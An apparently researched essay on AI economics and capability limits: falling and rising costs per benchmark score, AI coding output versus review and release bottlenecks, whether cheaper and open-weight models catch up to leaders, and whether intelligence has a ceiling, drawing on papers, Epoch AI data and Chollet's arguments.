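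At that pace, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the engineers' $120 in six to eight months. Ord had allowed for such a delay but expected it to get longer, which will happen if each new horizon starts out more expensive, relative to human work, than the one before. Epoch AI adds that the measured drop in prices may be partly an artefact, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

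### Cheaper and more expensive at the same time

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. They estimate that it also fell about fivefold a year on SWE-bench Verified, but they had data on so few models that it may not have fallen at all. Over the same period and on the same tests, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, though each test had only five to seven record-holders.

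These results don't conflict, because one is about the cost of a fixed score and the other is about the cost of the record score. Suppose this year's record is 60% and costs $10. Next year a score of 60% costs $1.25, an eighth as much, but the new record of 80% costs $50, five times as much as the old record did. If the price of a given score falls eightfold again the year after, 80% will cost $6.25, less than the $10 that 60% cost at the start.

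The share of progress that depended on higher spending varied by test. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer grew about 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about twofold when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, which is about half as many doublings a year. On the mathematics and software tests, progress at constant cost kept more than four-fifths of its pace.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. They used models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the price of those close to cost, and then removed the gains from hardware. This left the figure of about threefold a year, which may be slightly too low. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of their source describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises their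 GPQA estimate from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold.

#### Prices per token and per task

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu's index covers all models with known prices and benchmark scores, not only those offering the best value. The prices of existing models hardly moved, and all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

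Zhu's estimate also depends on a capability scale with the right spacing. When he left out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but one version of the estimate changed from a 59% fall per year to a 32% fall. A price index for AI therefore needs something close to an interval scale, not just an accurate ranking.

Most buyers want to know the price of a completed task. Zhu reported a result for this in August and withdrew it in November. Two of his three main estimates now show a rise and one shows a fall, but none rules out no change. The data can't settle the direction because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. The paper is therefore not evidence that completed tasks stopped getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance,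 by the cheapest route available, falls thirteenfold each year. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

The success rate matters as well:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, reports that a basic run costs $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. Astra costs 154 times as much per run and can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so GLM is cheaper per success if it gets more than one task in 154 right. This assumes that failures are harmless and easy to spot. When they aren't, Astra can easily be the better buy.

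Rising costs could also be worth paying. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader summarises OpenAI's position as saying that the value of the work rises exponentially along with the cost. This is possible even if time horizons show diminishing returns, since a finished month-long project may be worth far more than many short tasks. Testing the claim requires measuring the work's value, but most companies measure only its quantity.

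### More code, but not more use

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

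The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI, and other things at the company changed too. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

Returns on spending seem to have fallen steeply. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. That probably exaggerates the change, because July was the first month of Claude Code records and the figures leave out Cursor, an older tool that many developers were still using. The April cost is more informative. If AI caused the whole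 increase in pull requests since early 2025, each additional one cost about $37 in Claude Code fees, or about $61 if AI caused only the 1.46-fold increase. Either is cheap compared with an engineer's wages, as long as the changes are worth having.

The greater strain was on reviewers. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code can become harder to maintain long before anyone has to undo it.

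*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, found that the gains shrink at each stage between writing code and using software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Developers also put more new apps in the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads.

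Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows what this implies. If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight, then:

output = ((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI effort rises to 2.8, as commits did, and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited AI effort, output can't pass 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the ceiling would be higher if AI had more weight. The ceiling also rises if people put in more effort, or if AI takes over part of the human share, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

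Flat downloads are harder to interpret than small gains in releases. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace an older one without raising total downloads, and a lot of business software never reaches an app store. Still, 180% more commits does not mean anything close to 180% more useful software.

### Which ratio to read beside each total

The most useful ratio divides the total by whatever is likely to run out first. For training compute that is money, for pull requests it is reviewers' time, and for apps it is users' time.

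| Total | Ratio to read beside it | Sign of diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Effective compute per dollar | It grows more slowly, so budgets must supply more of the growth |
| Time horizon | Cost per success, as a share of human cost | The share at each new model's full horizon keeps rising |
| Record benchmark score | Cost of matching last year's record | It stops falling |
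| Pull requests | Share that a person has properly reviewed; spending per pull request | The share falls, or spending rises with no gain in value |
| Software releases | Use per release | It falls as releases multiply |
| Spending on agents | Value of finished work per dollar | It falls below what the same dollar would buy from people |

A worsening ratio doesn't mean that the total is about to flatten. The cost of record scores rose throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, but scores kept reaching new records because developers and their customers kept paying for them.

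## Does a ceiling let cheaper models catch up?

A developer that can't match the leaders' spending can still reach their scores later, once better chips and algorithms make those scores cheaper to reach. If the measure has a ceiling, the leader's score eventually has little room to rise, and the lower-spending developer closes the gap. On an open-ended measure, the gap usually lasts and often grows. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that the gap would close, based mainly on language model loss. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, a team of five that includes the same three researchers, worked out which other measures would also let the gap close.

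### Two developers on one path

Suppose two developers start with the same training compute, C₀. One spends the same amount every year, and the other triples its spending every year. Both get better chips, which multiply the compute per dollar by 1.36 a year, and better algorithms and data, which multiply its effect by 2.8. Fogelson and colleagues use these growth rates. After t years, effective compute is:

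cheaper developer: C₀ × (1.36 × 2.8)^t = C₀ × 3.8^t

leader: C₀ × (1.36 × 2.8 × 3.0)^t = C₀ × 11.4^t

After four years, the cheaper developer has about 210 times its original effective compute, and the leader has about 17,000 times. They follow the same path, but the cheaper developer moves more slowly:

pace = ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 = 0.55

After four years, the trailing developer reaches the level the leader reached after 2.2 years, so it is 1.8 years behind. After eight years it is 3.6 years behind, and the lag grows by more than five months every year. The lag is the same on any measure that rises with effective compute, because converting a score to another scale doesn't change the date on which a developer reached it.

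The gap in score does depend on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon. They start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leader's horizon double every seven months, so the cheaper developer's doubles about every 13. Their formulas give these values:

| Years | Leader's horizon | Cheaper developer's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Cheaper developer's success |
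|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 80 minutes | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 248 hours | 99.997% | 99.1% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between the leader and the cheaper developer shrinks from 33 percentage points after four years to less than one point after twelve. Over the same eight years, the leader's horizon grows from about 9 times the cheaper developer's to about 620 times. Fogelson and colleagues don't offer these numbers as forecasts, and the leading models have already exceeded them. The curve gives a horizon of less than eight hours for November 2026, when the best models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite.

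### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure *meek* if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, and *mighty* if it doesn't. If P(C) is the score at effective compute C, a measure is meek when, for any growth factors b > a > 1:

P(C₀ × b^t) − P(C₀ × a^t) → 0 as t → ∞

The analysis covers only measures that change smoothly with compute and never fall as compute rises. The second condition is reasonable, because a developer whose larger model does worse can go back to the smaller one.

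The paper's first main result is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A score that never falls and can't pass a fixed value must settle at some value. Both developers' compute grows without end along the same curve, so their scores settle at the same value. The same argument applies to loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling. A measure is also meek if the task limits it, even when its definition doesn't. Ratings of Hex programs, for example, have no defined maximum but stop rising at perfect play.

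The other main result covers measures with no upper limit. Such a measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof requires that the measure's slope against log log C eventually either keeps rising or keeps falling. Effective compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows by a fixed amount each year, and in the long run the leader's logarithm is about 1.8 times the cheaper developer's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap between the two developers therefore stays constant if the measure grows linearly with log log C, and disappears if it grows more slowly.

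Very few useful measures rise as slowly as log log C without stopping altogether. Increasing C from 10^25 to 10^50 operations raises log log C by a certain amount, and raising it by the same amount again takes 10^100 operations. In practice, then, whether cheaper models catch up nearly always depends on whether the measure has a limit. The number of nines and capability indexes rise roughly in line with log C, so the gap between cheaper and more expensive models grows by about the same amount every year. The time horizon seems to rise as a power of C, so its gap grows exponentially.

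The classification doesn't depend on spending growing exponentially, which can't last forever. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures are meek if compute grows as a power of time, for example as t² for one developer and t³ for the other, though convergence takes longer.

### One gap in loss, measured two ways

Gundlach and colleagues gave their cheaper developer $1,000 to train a model, enough for about 10^20 operations at the start. The leader begins with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 a year. They used a version of the Chinchilla formula in which:

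reducible loss = 1070 × C^−0.155

Both models start with a reducible loss of 0.85. The gap between them peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. But the cheaper model keeps falling further behind as a ratio. Its reducible loss is about twice the leader's when the gap peaks, seven times after ten years and more than 50 times after twenty.

To show that a small gap in loss means two models are similar, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts the text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 220 after twenty years. They interpret the increase as a sign of convergence, but 220 tokens is less than a page. A person would need far more text, because people can't see the probabilities that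 a model assigns.

Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Only a few of the tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have only slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since those models are no longer just learning to predict a fixed body of human text.

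### How long is temporary?

The full title of *AI* (2026), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief on the first paper, includes the claim that low-budget models "could soon match high-budget performance". Neither theorem supports "soon". With an older estimate of how fast loss falls with compute, the gap Gundlach and colleagues describe would peak after about ten years instead of three.

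Scores on harder tasks also take longer to converge. By the formulas behind the table above, the gap on four-hour tasks is 43 points after four years and still 21 after eight. After eight years, the leader succeeds on tasks of about 155 hours 86% of the time and the cheaper developer 14%. So although scores on each fixed test converge, people who keep writing harder tests will keep finding a large gap.

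The pace of 0.55 holds only if better algorithms reach everyone. If the cheaper developer got only half of the algorithmic gain, counted in doublings, its pace would drop to 0.34, and after four years it would reach the level the leader had reached after 1.4 years. Some algorithmic improvements also help large models more than small ones, which has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, bounded scores still converge eventually unless new methods stop spreading completely, but over the next five years the pace matters more than the limit.

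Some rewards go only to whoever is ahead. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, a model that scores 99.9% wins it over one that scores 99.8%. Fogelson and colleagues leave such rewards out of their framework because the rewards depend on both developers' scores. This is a serious gap for anyone using the framework to predict profits or military advantage, since a lead too small to matter on a benchmark may still decide who wins.

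Even if the scores really converge, that may not matter to the user. After twelve years, the cheaper model in the table still fails about 250 times as often on one-hour tasks, and a user who can't check the results might pay a great deal to avoid those failures.

### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people pay to run models rather than train them. Gundlach and colleagues expect users on a fixed budget to catch up much faster than developers on a fixed budget. They assume the size of the model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla formula, training compute rises roughly with the square of model size, so the effective compute of the model the user can afford grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. Eventually the user can afford to run the leading model itself, and the gap is zero.

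The result depends on the ninefold figure, which comes from falling prices. The user gains on the leader only if affordable size grows more than about 2.2-fold a year. Zhu estimated that prices across the whole market fell only 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate the user would fall further behind.

The data available in 2025 gave some support to the faster estimate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were closing in on the best models at any price. Because that test has a ceiling, we would expect this on either estimate, given enough time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leaders within a year. For training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough stand-in for compute. They called the data inconclusive,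 with a gap that seemed constant or widening.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them, are the usual example of cheaper competitors catching up. Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model on each day trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the period from 2023 to October 2025, it had found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

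The four-month figure is based on a lenient test for open-weight models. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the index. If its estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. The longer lag also fits the 8-point gap better, because the leading models gain 14 points a year and so take nearly seven months to gain 8.

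By either rule, the lag is far shorter than the two-developer example implies. A developer that had kept to a fixed budget since GPT-4 would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. But the makers of open-weight models don't have fixed budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10^24, almost three times as many, for V4-Pro sixteen months later. With a fixed budget, better chips would have allowed only about 1.5 times as many. According to @IT's Japanese report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, DeepSeek and several of its Chinese rivals have backing from sources such as an $8 billion state fund, and Alibaba uses its models to attract customers to its cloud business.

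If both sides' spending grows equally fast, the formulas give a roughly constant lag. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's effective compute would stay ln 10 / ln 11.4 years behind, or about 11 months. So the steady lag of open-weight models isn't evidence for or against the theorem about fixed budgets.

The lag may also be longer than the index suggests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones.

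Forecasts of the lag have not done well. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index to zero on that date. Dborin did not take this extrapolation very seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a related index. The lag had been 64 days when the model was released on 4 November, and it then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Averages over many months are therefore more informative than the lag on any one day.

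Part of the followers' progress may come from *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months as American companies block distillation and the United States tightens chip controls.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on a rival's computing hardware can permanently hold back its open-ended capabilities but only delay its bounded ones, as long as its chips and algorithms keep improving. A rival could still reach a fixed threshold of danger, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, while falling further behind on open-ended measures.

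## Is intelligence itself a ratio with a ceiling?

In March 2026, François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, wrote on X that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He was arguing against the view that intelligence is like height, with no upper limit, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvements matter less and less once the ball is nearly round. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* and thinks Chollet may be right.

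Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and there is no maximum. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" assumes intelligence has an interval scale, which nobody has shown.

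Chollet is right about the IQ of 10,000. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, so a score only measures how rare a result is. The rarest result among eight billion people would be about 195. A commenter in *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* points out that an IQ of 300 would mean one person in 10^40. But the flaws of the IQ scale don't show that intelligence has a ceiling.

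### Chollet's ratio

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" as much skill as it likes with built-in knowledge or training data. For a single task, his ratio is roughly:

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

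The numerator is larger when the task demands more that is new to the system. The full formula averages the ratio over many tasks. *chollet general intelligence test*, a set of notes on the paper, explains that if two systems perform a task equally well, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Someone who learns an unfamiliar card game in ten hands counts as more intelligent than someone who needs a hundred, unless the first player already knew a similar game.

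This ratio has a ceiling because a learner needs enough information to pick out the right answer. The formula itself doesn't put the ratio on a scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be any of 1,024 possibilities. Each yes-or-no question can at best halve the number left, so even a perfect learner needs ten questions. A learner that needs 12 is 83% efficient and can improve by a factor of at most 1.2, the same 1/η limit that applies to engines. One that needs 1,000 is 1% efficient.

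### From the ratio to the limits of AI

Chollet's posts imply an argument with four steps:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill.
2. That efficiency has a maximum.
3. Smart people are already fairly close to it.
4. Machines' other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, are mostly things that people can get from tools.

If all four steps hold, a more intelligent machine could do little that smart people with good tools couldn't. Chollet hedges the last two, accepting that individuals are not quite at the optimum and that machines will have "many advantages besides intelligence".

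The second step is fairly safe. Towell identifies the theoretical optimum as Solomonoff induction in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet. This ideal method of prediction considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It would need unlimited computation, so no real computer can run it. The practical ceiling is therefore lower, by an unknown amount.

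### How close are people to the optimum?

Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum for learning from few examples. He cites their score of about 85% on the ARC puzzles, where AI systems scored much lower. That comparison is out of date, since Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by July 2026. It was weak evidence even when it held, because beating the AI systems of the day doesn't show that people are near a theoretical limit.

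People learn language from much less text than AI models. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million by the age of 30. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as much text. This comparison overstates people's efficiency, because they also learn by seeing and doing and are born with whatever evolution has built in. It also doesn't show how close people are to the best possible efficiency. If the best possible learner needed only a million words, people would be 0.3% as efficient.

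Others who define an ideal of this kind place people well below it. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction from data and flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible. This ideal also has a ceiling, since nothing can be better than flawless, but Zenil says that people miss some of the patterns that exist. His definition rules out human superintelligence, so it can't show how far below the ceiling people are.

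#### Efficiency and skill

Even if people learned at 99% of the optimal efficiency, AI systems could still become much more skilled than people. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero was a very inefficient learner by Chollet's definition, yet it became far stronger than any human player in nine hours of training.

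As with the engine, only the efficiency of learning has a ceiling. A system's skill depends on how efficiently it learns from experience and also on how much experience it gets, so a limit on intelligence does not imply a limit on ability. Chollet's own remark about buying skill makes the same point.

His ratio matters most where experience is scarce. A computer can generate millions of chess games, but a country holds a national election only every few years, and no amount of spending can add to the record of past ones. When data are this scarce, a system has to make good use of what exists, so the ceiling on learning efficiency could limit how well it does.

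### One optimum or many?

Towell mainly objects that "near the optimum" has no meaning until someone specifies the problems. He relies on the *no free lunch* theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if we know a coin's first two tosses and have to predict the third, the rules "same as the last toss" and "opposite of the last toss" are each right in four of the eight possible sequences. One rule does better than the other only if some sequences are more likely than others. Towell concludes that evolution fitted human minds to our ancestors' problems, and that we must be poor at other problems.

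The conclusion may be true, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem averages over every logically possible problem, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. The real world is full of regularities, so one method could do well on almost every problem anyone faces. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made this reply to an earlier essay by Chollet. The commenter also noted that people and animals were already much more general than the machine learning of the time.

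The limits of working memory give Towell better evidence. People can consider only about seven items at once. He argues that a notebook doesn't remove this limit, because it stores items without letting anyone grasp them all together. Some patterns appear only when all the items are considered together. For example, if someone tosses eight coins many times and keeps only the results with an even number of heads, any seven of the coins look completely random, although together they determine the eighth.

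That example also shows where Towell goes too far. Anyone with a pencil can find the pattern by counting the heads one coin at a time, so a long series of small steps can sometimes replace a large working memory. But the steps can take too long. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables from 500, and a person who checked one group a second would need almost 50 million years.

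Towell's real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. Biologists had tried for decades to predict these shapes reliably with computers, and AlphaFold succeeded by accounting for how all the parts of the protein affect one another. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. The fourth step of his argument would then still hold, but only because "tools" would include the AI systems whose limits are in dispute.

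Towell therefore prefers to think of intelligence as a shape with many dimensions, such as learning efficiency, speed, breadth and the number of things a mind can consider together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that without a single ranking from less to more intelligent, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially on a chart. The same reasoning counts against a single ceiling. Each dimension may have its own limit, and a system could be near one limit but far from the others.

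Large differences in intelligence remain even if no single scale can measure it. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence is not one simple number but maintains that there are levels AI has not reached. A mouse and a person differ in many dimensions, yet few people would hesitate to call the person more intelligent.

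### A formal measure that cannot pass 1

Chollet's definition is one of many. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 of them into one sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the agent's average success there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Σ sums the products over all environments that a computer could simulate.

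The weights add up to no more than 1, so Legg and Hutter's measure can't exceed 1 either, although the verbal definition it is based on has no obvious limit. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. Like Solomonoff induction, on which it is based, AIXI needs unlimited computation.

We can learn little from this kind of ceiling about how much room is left in practice. An environment that takes two bits to describe can add up to 0.25 to the score, while one that takes 30 bits can add less than a billionth. If the 30-bit environment were a laboratory where success meant curing a disease, an agent that went from complete failure to complete success would gain almost nothing on Υ, even though the cure would matter to patients. K also can't be computed in general, and it depends on the programming language, so nobody can use the formula to find out how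 close people are to AIXI.

### Ceilings set by the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that remains however good the judgement is, because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit on many important tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, and they make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

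#### Forecasting

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, then:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is irreducible and the second is the forecaster's own error, much as a language model's loss splits into entropy and excess error. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. One who knows nothing and says 50% expects 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse than perfect.

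As with a language model's loss, the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. If a new poll shows that the same event has a 90% chance, the best expected score drops from 0.21 to 0.09. An AI system could therefore beat trained people by reading more, even if those people already make the best possible use of what they have read. Extra information can lower the floor only so far, though. Smith mentions chaos, the growth of small errors that also limits weather forecasts.

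Existing tournaments have not settled the question. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, while the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about whether AI will clearly surpass trained people, so a result with the model still behind could neither confirm nor refute it. A tie would also fit their view, because forecasters at the same error floor should all have about the same score.

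It would also take many questions to show clearly that one forecaster is better. In the example above, the perfect forecaster's advantage over one who says 60% is 0.01 per question on average, but luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about nine times that much. It takes about 340 independent questions before the advantage is twice its standard error.

#### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

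Persuasion has a ceiling, because no one can persuade more than 100% of an audience. But if an AI system was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, the canvassers achieved at most a little over a third of the best possible result. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion.

The donation evidence doesn't refute the narrower prediction about self-interest. Donations are a better test than changes of opinion in a survey, because donors give up money. But many donors are glad to have given, and talking someone into a donation is very different from talking them into handing over their savings or betraying their employer. The canvassers' results also can't show where the ceiling is, only that it was well above what the canvassers achieved.

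#### Tasks with little room and tasks with a lot

Smith suggests that people may already be near the limit at recommending lunch. The mathematician Terence Tao is far better than other people at mathematics but probably not at choosing a restaurant, and AI may never choose much better than a thoughtful friend. This seems plausible if the friend knows the person well. A system that had read every review and remembered every meal the person had enjoyed might still do better because it would have more information, just as a forecaster does after a new poll.

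A task can also have a definite ceiling that people are far from reaching. Chess is the standard example, and Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an exception. Davidmanheim (2025) observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that experts can mostly follow what a superhuman chess program is doing, because it is still playing chess. Strong players can learn from its games but still can't beat it.

### How far could computing efficiency rise?

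Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from efficiency in learning. Energy efficiency has a physical ceiling that is easier to calculate than any limit on intelligence. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit allows about 240,000 times as many operations per joule. The 1,000 bits is a guess, and with 10,000 bits the factor would be 24,000. Present kinds of chips will probably stop improving long before either limit. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle pass both.

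By these figures, the H100 operates at well under 0.01% of its physical limit, while the best silicon solar cells reach 96% of theirs. Even if learning efficiency in Chollet's sense could not improve further, the cost of running an AI system could still fall a long way before reaching a physical limit.

### One judgement and a million

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a condition correctly 90% of the time, and the test results are too noisy for anyone to exceed 93%. An AI system at that ceiling would be 3 percentage points more accurate. But if the doctor sees 20 patients a day and the system can assess 20,000, the system makes about 18,600 correct diagnoses a day and the doctor makes 18. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of diagnoses, which the ceiling on accuracy doesn't limit.

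Smith considers this the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres. Speed is a similar advantage, since a system that thinks no better than a good engineer, but 50 times as fast, can do a working week's thinking in under an hour. It can also cover a wider range of subjects. A person needs years of training for each profession, while a single model can learn medicine, law and Korean before anyone uses it.

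A small edge can become valuable through repetition alone, even if the forecaster's judgement doesn't improve. A forecaster who wins 52% of even-money bets gains an average of four cents for each dollar staked. After 100 one-dollar bets, the expected profit is $4, and bad luck can easily produce a loss. After 10,000 bets, the expected profit is $400, and the chance of a loss is about one in 30,000.

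The bets have to be independent, however. If 10,000 copies of a model each bet a dollar on the same election, they win or lose together.

More thinking doesn't always produce the facts that a decision needs, either. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts without adding new ones. AI systems can add facts by designing and running experiments, and many copies can plan many experiments at once. But adding copies doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.
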